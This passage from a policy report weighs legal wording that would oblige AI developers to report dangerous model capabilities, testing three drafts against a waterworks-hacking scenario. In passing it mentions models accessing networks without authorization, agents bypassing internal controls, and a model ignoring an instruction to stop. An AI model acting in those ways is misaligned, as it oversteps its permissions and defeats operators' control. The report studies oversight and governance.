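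If the laboratory's network had been badly configured and the model had reached a real pumping station before someone stopped it, the developer would have had a near miss to report, even though the model's ability would have been the same. A near-miss rule would therefore require a report only from the developer with the careless laboratory, although the waterworks would need the warning just as much in either case.

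GovAI's other recommendations would be useful in a capability-reporting law. Its proposed rules on preserving data would make it harder for a developer to delete an inconvenient test result. It also suggests trying out safe harbors, which protect companies from some consequences of reporting, to encourage early and candid reports.

### Proposals and voluntary sharing

Two years before Moran's bill, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) proposed a clearinghouse to which developers and others would send evidence of abilities with both useful and dangerous applications. The clearinghouse would pass important reports to people who could prepare defenses, which is the step missing from Moran's bill. Another proposal from that year called for developers to share safety information with trusted recipients in government and industry. Public databases of AI incidents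 already held thousands of reports by then, but these covered harm from systems in use, not risks that nobody had yet encountered.

AI companies have adopted part of this idea voluntarily. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several leading developers, have agreed to share information about "capabilities of concern" as well as vulnerabilities and threats. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* argues that managing these risks depends on getting timely information to the right people.

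The waterworks finding seems an obvious candidate for such sharing. Other developers could test their own models for the same ability and restrict it before release. A report to a regulator might not achieve this as quickly. But a company can legally keep quiet, and its rivals may be the people it least wants to tell about an embarrassing error in its risk assessment. Somebody would also still have to warn plant operators, who are not members of the Forum.

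### The White House's demand for incident reports

Without waiting for Congress, the Trump administration announced on October 9 that AI companies must report security incidents immediately and correct the problems, according to AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026). An Anthropic model had accessed government networks without authorization. A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, was to oversee the process.

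The task force formally adopted its charter the following week, Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The task force also told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

It is unclear what would happen to a company that failed to report. AiSeek calls the reporting mandatory but says the administration had not specified penalties. The task force's accord with the leading developers is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). To encourage reporting, the task force urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost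 Incident Reporting*.

Under the accord, developers have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX among the companies involved. An auditor might find the engineer's result in a test log, but that would help the waterworks only if the auditor could pass it on. The October demand would probably not cover the result, because it concerns incidents such as a model entering a network without permission, and the engineer's model entered only the system she had given it.

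## Draft wording for a capability-reporting duty, tested on cases

A legislature that wanted to make the waterworks finding reportable could start from California's SB 53, which already specifies who must report, to which office, and the penalty for failing to report. It could remove the references to harm from the definition of a critical safety incident (Draft A), add capabilities to that definition (Draft B), or write a separate duty (Draft C). The drafts are illustrations written for this report, not legislators' proposals, and they amend the Act's text as AGORA reproduces it.

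### Draft A: removing the words about harm

> *Draft A (this report's illustration)*
>
> In section 22757.11(d), the definition of "critical safety incident":
>
> - in paragraph (1), on access to model weights, strike "that results in death or bodily injury";
> - replace paragraph (2) with "An event that caused, or could reasonably have been expected to cause, harm on the scale described in subdivision (c)."; and
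> - in paragraph (3), on loss of control, strike "causing death or bodily injury".

Paragraph (2) needs new wording because it covers only harm. Striking "Harm resulting from" would leave only the materialization of a catastrophic risk, which, read strictly, still requires more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

Draft A would make near misses reportable. Suppose a model running the pumps at a waterworks ignores the operator's instruction to stop, and staff cut the power before anyone is hurt. SB 53 doesn't require the developer to report that today. Draft A would treat it as a loss of control and give the developer 15 days to report it. The developer would also have to report a theft of the model's weights, even if police caught the thief before he used them. The Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents bypassed internal controls, would probably also qualify.

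The engineer's finding would still not qualify if the definition did not require harm. The definition would then cover only thefts, accidents and deceptions, and her test went as planned. She had permission to use the model, it did what she asked, and nothing happened that could have hurt anyone.

Draft A would also cover some trivial cases. SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control", and its injury requirement currently keeps small failures out. Without that requirement, a developer might have to report a coding assistant that deletes a file after its user has told it to stop, or an employee who opens a folder of weights without permission. A legislature could prevent this by extending the test in paragraph (2) to the other paragraphs. Similarly, Canada's product-safety Act requires a report of an event that hurt nobody only if the event could reasonably have been expected to cause death or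 serious harm to health.

### Draft B: treating a new capability as an incident

The same Canadian Act counts a product's dangerous characteristics as incidents, so its definition covers dangers as well as events. Draft B does the same for capabilities and changes nothing else in SB 53.

> *Draft B (this report's illustration)*
>
> In section 22757.11(d), add: "(5) A newly found capability of a deployed frontier model that may reasonably be expected to result in a catastrophic risk. For this paragraph, it does not matter whether a human directs the model."

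The second sentence is necessary because the Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes any cyberattack that a human directs, however large, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out. Someone who used the model to attack a waterworks would probably direct the attack, so the definition would probably not cover it.

Draft B is attractive mainly because it needs so little drafting. The developer would report to the same office by the same deadline, with the same exemption from public records requests and right to amend its report. If the developer repeated the test on March 10, 2027, and discovered the capability, its report would be due by March 25.

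But SB 53's procedures suit events better than capabilities. The 15-day deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, and a developer can discover a capability gradually. The Act lets the Office of Emergency Services send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. It does not list those who most need to know, which are the company that makes the control software and a waterworks run by a city.

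The word "newly" causes a different problem because it makes the duty to report a finding depend on what the developer already knew, rather than on what it had disclosed. The duty would perversely apply to a developer that honestly missed the ability, but not to one that knew of it at release and left it out of the published assessment.

The legislature would also have to change a second definition. SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" once for company reports and again, in the Labor Code, for whistleblowers. The Act protects employees who warn of a catastrophic risk only if their job involves the risk of critical safety incidents as the Labor Code defines them. If Draft B changed only the first definition, an engineer who only tests capabilities might lack that protection.

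### Draft C: a separate duty to report capabilities

Draft C takes its trigger from section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act and most of its vocabulary from SB 53.

> *Draft C (this report's illustration)*
>
> (a) A large frontier developer that obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a frontier model it has deployed has a reportable capability shall inform the Office of Emergency Services, unless it knows that the Office already has adequate information.
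>
> (b) A capability is reportable if it could materially contribute to a catastrophic risk and the developer did not disclose it in the last assessment it published before obtaining the information. The graver the possible harm, the less likely it needs to be.
>
> (c) In this section, a model's capabilities include what it can do with tools or changes that users could readily add. "Catastrophic risk" includes risk from conduct that a human directs, and from a series of connected incidents.
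>
> (d) An assessment discloses a capability only if it states what the model can do, how reliably, and what skill and tools a user needs. A passage the developer has redacted counts only if the Office holds the full text.
>
> (e) The developer shall send a first notice within 72 hours of obtaining the information and a full report within 15 days, and shall correct them as it learns more. The full report shall name the developer's other models that may have the same capability. If tests show that safeguards under the developer's control reliably block the capability, the developer may omit the first notice.
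>
> (f) A developer has information when an employee or contractor who can appreciate its significance has it, or when checking a warning with reasonable care would have revealed it.
>
> (g) A report is not an admission, and the developer may deny in it that the capability exists or is dangerous.
>
> (h) A report, and anything the developer later adds to it, is exempt from the California Public Records Act. The Office shall restrict access to staff who need it, and shall promptly give people who can reduce the danger the information they need to do so.
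>
> (i) The state may not use a timely report as evidence that an earlier assessment was false or misleading. A developer may not retaliate against anyone who in good faith tells it or the Office about a capability.

The legislature should name the new duty in SB 53's penalty provision, which already covers unreported incidents, missing documents, false statements and breaches of a developer's own framework. That provision applies only to large frontier developers, although smaller ones must also report incidents. Draft C covers only large developers because only they must publish a risk assessment, which a new finding can be compared with. This limit could exclude a small company with a dangerous model. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI could identify only two frontier developers from public information, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was large. Both numbers have probably grown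 since.

### Why Draft C is worded this way

Draft C refers to a capability instead of a defect so a developer can't answer that its model, like a sharp knife, is working properly. It includes what the model can do with added tools because the developer in the test case could otherwise argue that the ability belonged to the tools. Changes to a model can also make it dangerous. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered an AI system for designing medicines to favor toxic molecules instead of rejecting them. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 possible chemical warfare agents.

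The word "could" sets a low threshold for probability, and the link to catastrophic risk sets a high one for severity. But SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" one, so a developer might argue that an unlikely attack is not a material risk, which would leave "could" with no effect. The second sentence of paragraph (b), adapted from the guidance on American chemical law, is meant to prevent this by making a small chance enough when an attack might kill hundreds of people.

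The Institute for Law & AI criticizes the Act's threshold of 50 casualties as difficult to calculate, and notes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently be too small for a whistleblower to report. Draft C keeps the figure but makes it easier to apply, because the developer only has to decide whether the harm could pass 50. For a city's water supply, that is a short calculation. However, Draft C does not cover abilities that would hurt people one at a time, such as helping a stalker find his victim.

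Paragraph (c) also deals with the Act's requirement that all the harm come from a single incident. An attacker who used the model on ten small waterworks over a month and seriously injured six people at each would injure 60 people, but only six in any single incident. The version of SB 53 that the Assembly Committee analyzed in July 2025 covered a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as a single incident, and Draft C restores that broader coverage.

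Comparing the finding with the last published assessment spares the developer from reporting what is already public and makes the duty easier to check. The comparison uses the last assessment published before the finding, so a developer can't avoid reporting by adding a sentence to its website afterwards. Redactions need a separate rule, because a passage that only the developer can read doesn't warn anyone. SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, as long as they keep the full text for five years.

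Whether safeguards should exempt a developer from reporting is harder to decide. If a model reliably refuses to attack control software, its users pose little immediate danger, and a regulator with few staff may prefer not to receive a report. But users find ways around refusals, thieves may copy the weights and remove the safeguards, and another company's model may have the same skill and no safeguards. An exemption would also let developers judge their own safeguards. Draft C therefore requires a report either way, but allows 15 days if the developer has evidence that the safeguards work. Developers don't get this extra time for models whose weights have been published, because they no longer control the safeguards.

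The short first notice follows the Canadian pattern, in which companies must send what they know within two days of becoming aware of an incident and manufacturers must send a written report within ten. Health Canada gives the example of a manager who hears on a Monday that a new dishwasher has caught fire, finds the complaint hard to believe and spends the week making inquiries, so that a report on Friday is two days late. The engineer's manager, who wanted the test repeated, is in much the same position, although a single success against a badly configured copy of a controller is weaker evidence than a fire. If the evidence reasonably supports the conclusion only after the repeat on March 10, the developer must send its first notice by March 13 and its full report by March 25.

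A company that reports this early will sometimes be wrong. Health Canada lets a company revise its assessment if it later decides that there was no incident, and the company can conclude in its full report that no corrective measure is necessary if it gives reasons and evidence. Draft C includes a right to correct a report for the same reason. Its rule on admissions comes from the Consumer Product Safety Commission's regulation (2019). Together, these two provisions make it easier to report a doubtful finding than to argue internally about whether the doubt is large enough.

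The confidentiality paragraph also covers information that the developer volunteers later. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (2014) protects such information too. Without that protection, a company would have reason to stop cooperating after its first report. SB 53 limits access to summaries of internal-use risk to staff who need them, but it does not limit access to incident reports in this way. Draft C applies the stricter rule. The legislature would also have to explain why the public should not see the reports, because California's constitution requires such a finding when a law limits access to official records.

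The main practical use of a report is to warn other people, because the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make a company change its behavior, as the Institute for Law & AI observes. Draft C adds no such powers, but it requires the Office to warn those who can act. The software's maker would learn of the flaws, and the waterworks would learn which equipment to disconnect, even if the developer insisted that nothing was wrong.

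Paragraph (i) protects companies that test models. SB 53 already excuses a false statement if the developer made it reasonably and in good faith, but a company's lawyers may not want to rely on that when its own report is the best evidence against the company. The protection covers only the old assessment, so the state can still penalize the developer for repeating it to a customer after March 10. The Institute for Law & AI found that SB 53 gives outside companies that evaluate models no protection from retaliation, and the second half of the paragraph adds that protection.

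Employees would gain some protection without any further drafting. California law protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 53, but only some employees are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. Once failing to report a capability becomes a violation, the engineer would be protected if she reported that failure. She would need reasonable cause to believe that her employer had broken the law, which is much easier to show than the probability of a disaster.

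### The drafts applied to cases

The table applies each draft by itself to the test case, a near miss and six harder cases.

| Case | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test case: staff find that a released model can break into industrial control software | No | Probably, though the developer can argue that no one should expect an attack | Yes |
| A near miss: a model ignores an instruction to stop, and staff cut the power in time | Yes | No | Only if it reveals an undisclosed ability |
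| The model gives out information that is already in public manuals | No | No | No |
| The model's score on a hacking benchmark rises from 61 to 63 percent | No | Probably not | No, unless the gain makes an attack materially easier |
| Two teams of testers disagree about whether the model can do it | No | Unclear, because the developer may not have "discovered" anything | Yes, if the worrying result is reasonably credible |
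| Outside researchers send the developer evidence of the ability | No | Yes, but it is unclear when the 15 days begin | Yes, from when a competent employee has it or should have had it |
| The developer advertises the ability | No | Not if it knew of the ability at release | Not if its published assessment describes the ability |
| Safeguards block the ability | No | Doubtful | Yes, within 15 days |

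Draft A would require too little reporting in every row but one, where it may require too much. It would work best alongside one of the other two drafts, because neither reliably covers near misses.

The row on public information depends on an exclusion in SB 53 that both other drafts inherit. A risk doesn't count as catastrophic if it comes from information that people can find in much the same form elsewhere. For example, if the model tells a user a controller's default password, and the manufacturer prints that password in its manual, the developer has nothing to report. The exclusion covers only information that a model gives out, so it would not excuse a model that logs in to a hundred controllers and changes their settings. Availability from other AI models also doesn't count. A developer whose model catches up with a competitor's would therefore have to report under Draft C, even if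 the Office already knew about the competitor's model. Some reports would repeat earlier ones, but each developer has to restrict its own model.

Small gains are a problem mainly when they accumulate. Suppose a developer publishes an assessment in which its model breaks into a controller in 2 of 100 attempts. The developer then makes five minor updates, each of which adds three successes per 100 attempts. None is a striking discovery, so Draft B might never apply. Under Draft C, the developer compares the latest result, 17 in 100, with the published 2 in 100. The model has become more than eight times as reliable, so the developer must report the increase.

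For the disputed evaluation, suppose one team sees the model break into a controller in 6 of 50 attempts and a second team sees no success in 50. If the two tests were the same and the six successes fell at random among the 100 attempts, the chance that the first team would get all six is about 1 in 75, so the teams' methods probably differ. Perhaps the first used an unrealistic copy of the controller, or the second gave the model poor tools. Draft C requires the developer to report the disagreement before resolving it, unless the first team's test was plainly unsound. Some of those reports will turn out to be mistaken. Draft B lets the developer wait until it is satisfied that it has discovered something, so a company that would prefer not to report could delay.

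A complete log from outside researchers reasonably supports a conclusion if the developer can reproduce it in an afternoon, but a screenshot from an anonymous account doesn't. The developer can't gain time by leaving such a log in a support inbox. Large developers will receive many exaggerated claims, and Draft C requires them to have someone competent read the plausible ones.

Draft C can require too little reporting when a developer is open about a dangerous ability. A company might state in its assessment that its model breaks into control software in half of all attempts, and advertise this to water companies. It would have nothing to report, although many plant operators will never read the assessment. If the company advertised the ability but left it out of the assessment, it would have to report an ability it had already made public. That unnecessary report is only a small nuisance.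 The lack of a report in the first case is more serious, but a reporting duty would do little to fix it, because the government can read the assessment too.

### Objections to Draft C

The most fundamental objection is that nobody agrees on how to measure what a model can do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the working group report that SB 53 was meant to implement, acknowledges the "lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation". The same model can pass or fail a test depending on its tools, its instructions and the number of attempts, so two honest developers with equally capable models might reach opposite conclusions about whether to report.

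A classroom exercise at MIT shows how hard it can be to judge whether a capability is reportable. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, students used chatbots to explore whether people without specialized training could get help in making a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had given them the names of four possible pathogens, detailed protocols, and advice on which DNA suppliers might not screen orders. These results suggest a reportable capability, but the exercise didn't test whether a novice could follow the protocols in a laboratory, and a library might have supplied some of the same information.

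Draft C answers this objection only in part. It doesn't need a universal measure, because each developer uses whatever test it considers sound and compares the result with its own earlier statement. Developers already rely on such tests when deciding whether to release a model, so the results should be reliable enough to report to a public official. In a case like the MIT exercise, the developer could report what the students did and explain why it was unimpressed. But the less direct the test, the more the decision to report depends on judgment, and penalties for a wrong judgment would be hard to justify. The state could reasonably reserve penalties for companies that ignored a clear result.

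Another objection is that models improve so fast that developers would never stop reporting. Suppose a developer tests each of its five released models every month for 20 dangerous skills, which produces 1,200 results a year. If every improvement were reportable, the Office would receive hundreds of reports a year from this developer and learn little from most of them. If only results that go materially beyond the published assessment are reportable, and 1 percent do, it would receive 12. The developer can also stop the repeated reports at any time by publishing a new assessment, which the public should have had anyway.

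However, this reply gives developers a reason to disclose everything vaguely in their assessments. A sentence like "the model may assist with some cyberattacks" would cover almost any later finding. Paragraph (d) is meant to prevent this by requiring developers to state how reliable the ability is and what a user needs to use it. Even so, some companies will overstate their models' abilities to be safe, which will make it harder for readers to tell which dangers are real.

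Leaks are the most worrying possibility. An office that holds every developer's capability reports holds a guide to which public model is best for which crime. Even without technical details, a thief who knew the model's name and the type of target would know where to start. The developer can leave the flaws themselves out of the report and send them directly to the software's maker, and the Office can limit who reads the reports. These precautions would reduce the damage from a leak but not rule one out. Even without a report, though, the ability isn't fully secret, because the developer's staff and contractors already know about it and any customer could discover it by experiment. Keeping the report from the Office therefore protects the waterworks only until an attacker finds out some other way.

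The case for reporting is weakest when the developer has published the weights and nobody can repair the flaws quickly. A leak of the report would then do lasting harm, and an early warning would do little more than let operators disconnect some equipment. Operators could still use the time to move pumps to manual control, so it would usually be better for the Office to know.

### Open standard, fixed list or developers' own thresholds

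Many of these difficulties arise because Draft C relies on an open standard, "could materially contribute to a catastrophic risk", which each developer has to interpret. A legislature could replace it with a fixed list of reportable capabilities. The July 2025 version of SB 53 defined four dangerous capabilities, and Representative Moran's bill in the U.S. House names several and lets the Secretary of Commerce add others. With a list, developers know in advance what to test for, and there is less to dispute in court.

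A list may miss the most valuable reports, because they may concern abilities nobody thought to include. If a model unexpectedly learned to take control of delivery drones, a list of weapons and cyberattacks might cover it only if read very loosely. Broad entries would cover too much, since ordinary software can "assist in a cyberattack". Somebody also has to keep the list current. From January 2027, SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend annual updates to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. This requirement does not mention the kinds of catastrophic risk, and the department can only recommend changes. Bommasani and colleagues advise legislators to allow for replacing what a threshold measures, not just its value. That would require a regulator with power to make rules.

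Thresholds from developers' own frameworks avoid some of this. SB 53 already requires large developers to publish how they define and assess these thresholds, and the people who write them know the models best. For example, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes Google's threshold for cyberattacks, which a model reaches if it can help enough with high-impact attacks to cut their cost by a factor of ten or more. This is much more definite than "catastrophic risk". It is also lenient on developers, because a model that cut the cost by a factor of nine would not reach it, even though the danger to a target such as a waterworks would be about the same.

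Developers can also move their thresholds. SB 53 allows a large developer to change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that expected a test result to cross a threshold could raise the threshold first. A reporting law could prevent that by applying the lowest threshold the developer had published in the previous year. Checking whether a developer had tested honestly would be harder. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes the Act for having no systematic way to verify that companies keep their commitments, and for leaving enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. California passed a separate law on independent verification organizations in September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). Outside verifiers could compare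 test logs with thresholds if a reporting law gave them that task and access to the logs.

| | Open standard | Fixed list | Developers' own thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what is reportable | The developer first, then the state and the courts | The legislature or a regulator | The developer, in advance |
| Does it cover an unforeseen ability? | Yes | Only if the wording happens to fit | Rarely |
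| How certain is the duty? | Least certain | Fairly certain, if the entries are narrow | Most certain |
| Easiest way to avoid a report | Argue that the risk is not material | Argue that the ability is not on the list | Set the threshold high |

A legislature doesn't have to choose only one. Section 15(b), in the U.S. Code, combines specific rules with general standards, and Draft C could do the same with one more paragraph:

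> (j) An undisclosed capability is reportable without further proof of risk if it is on a list the Office has adopted by regulation, or if it reaches the lowest threshold the developer published for that capability in the previous year. A capability that meets neither condition may still be reportable under paragraph (b).

With this addition, a developer could no longer call a listed ability harmless, and a developer with high thresholds would still be subject to the open standard. The state could apply its full penalties to violations of the list and the thresholds from the first day. Under the open standard, it could at first penalize only deliberate concealment, then extend the penalties to careless mistakes once the Office had published enough worked examples to show developers what they must report. The test case would be reportable whether or not anyone had foreseen it, and if the list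 included attacks on industrial control software, the developer would have little left to dispute.
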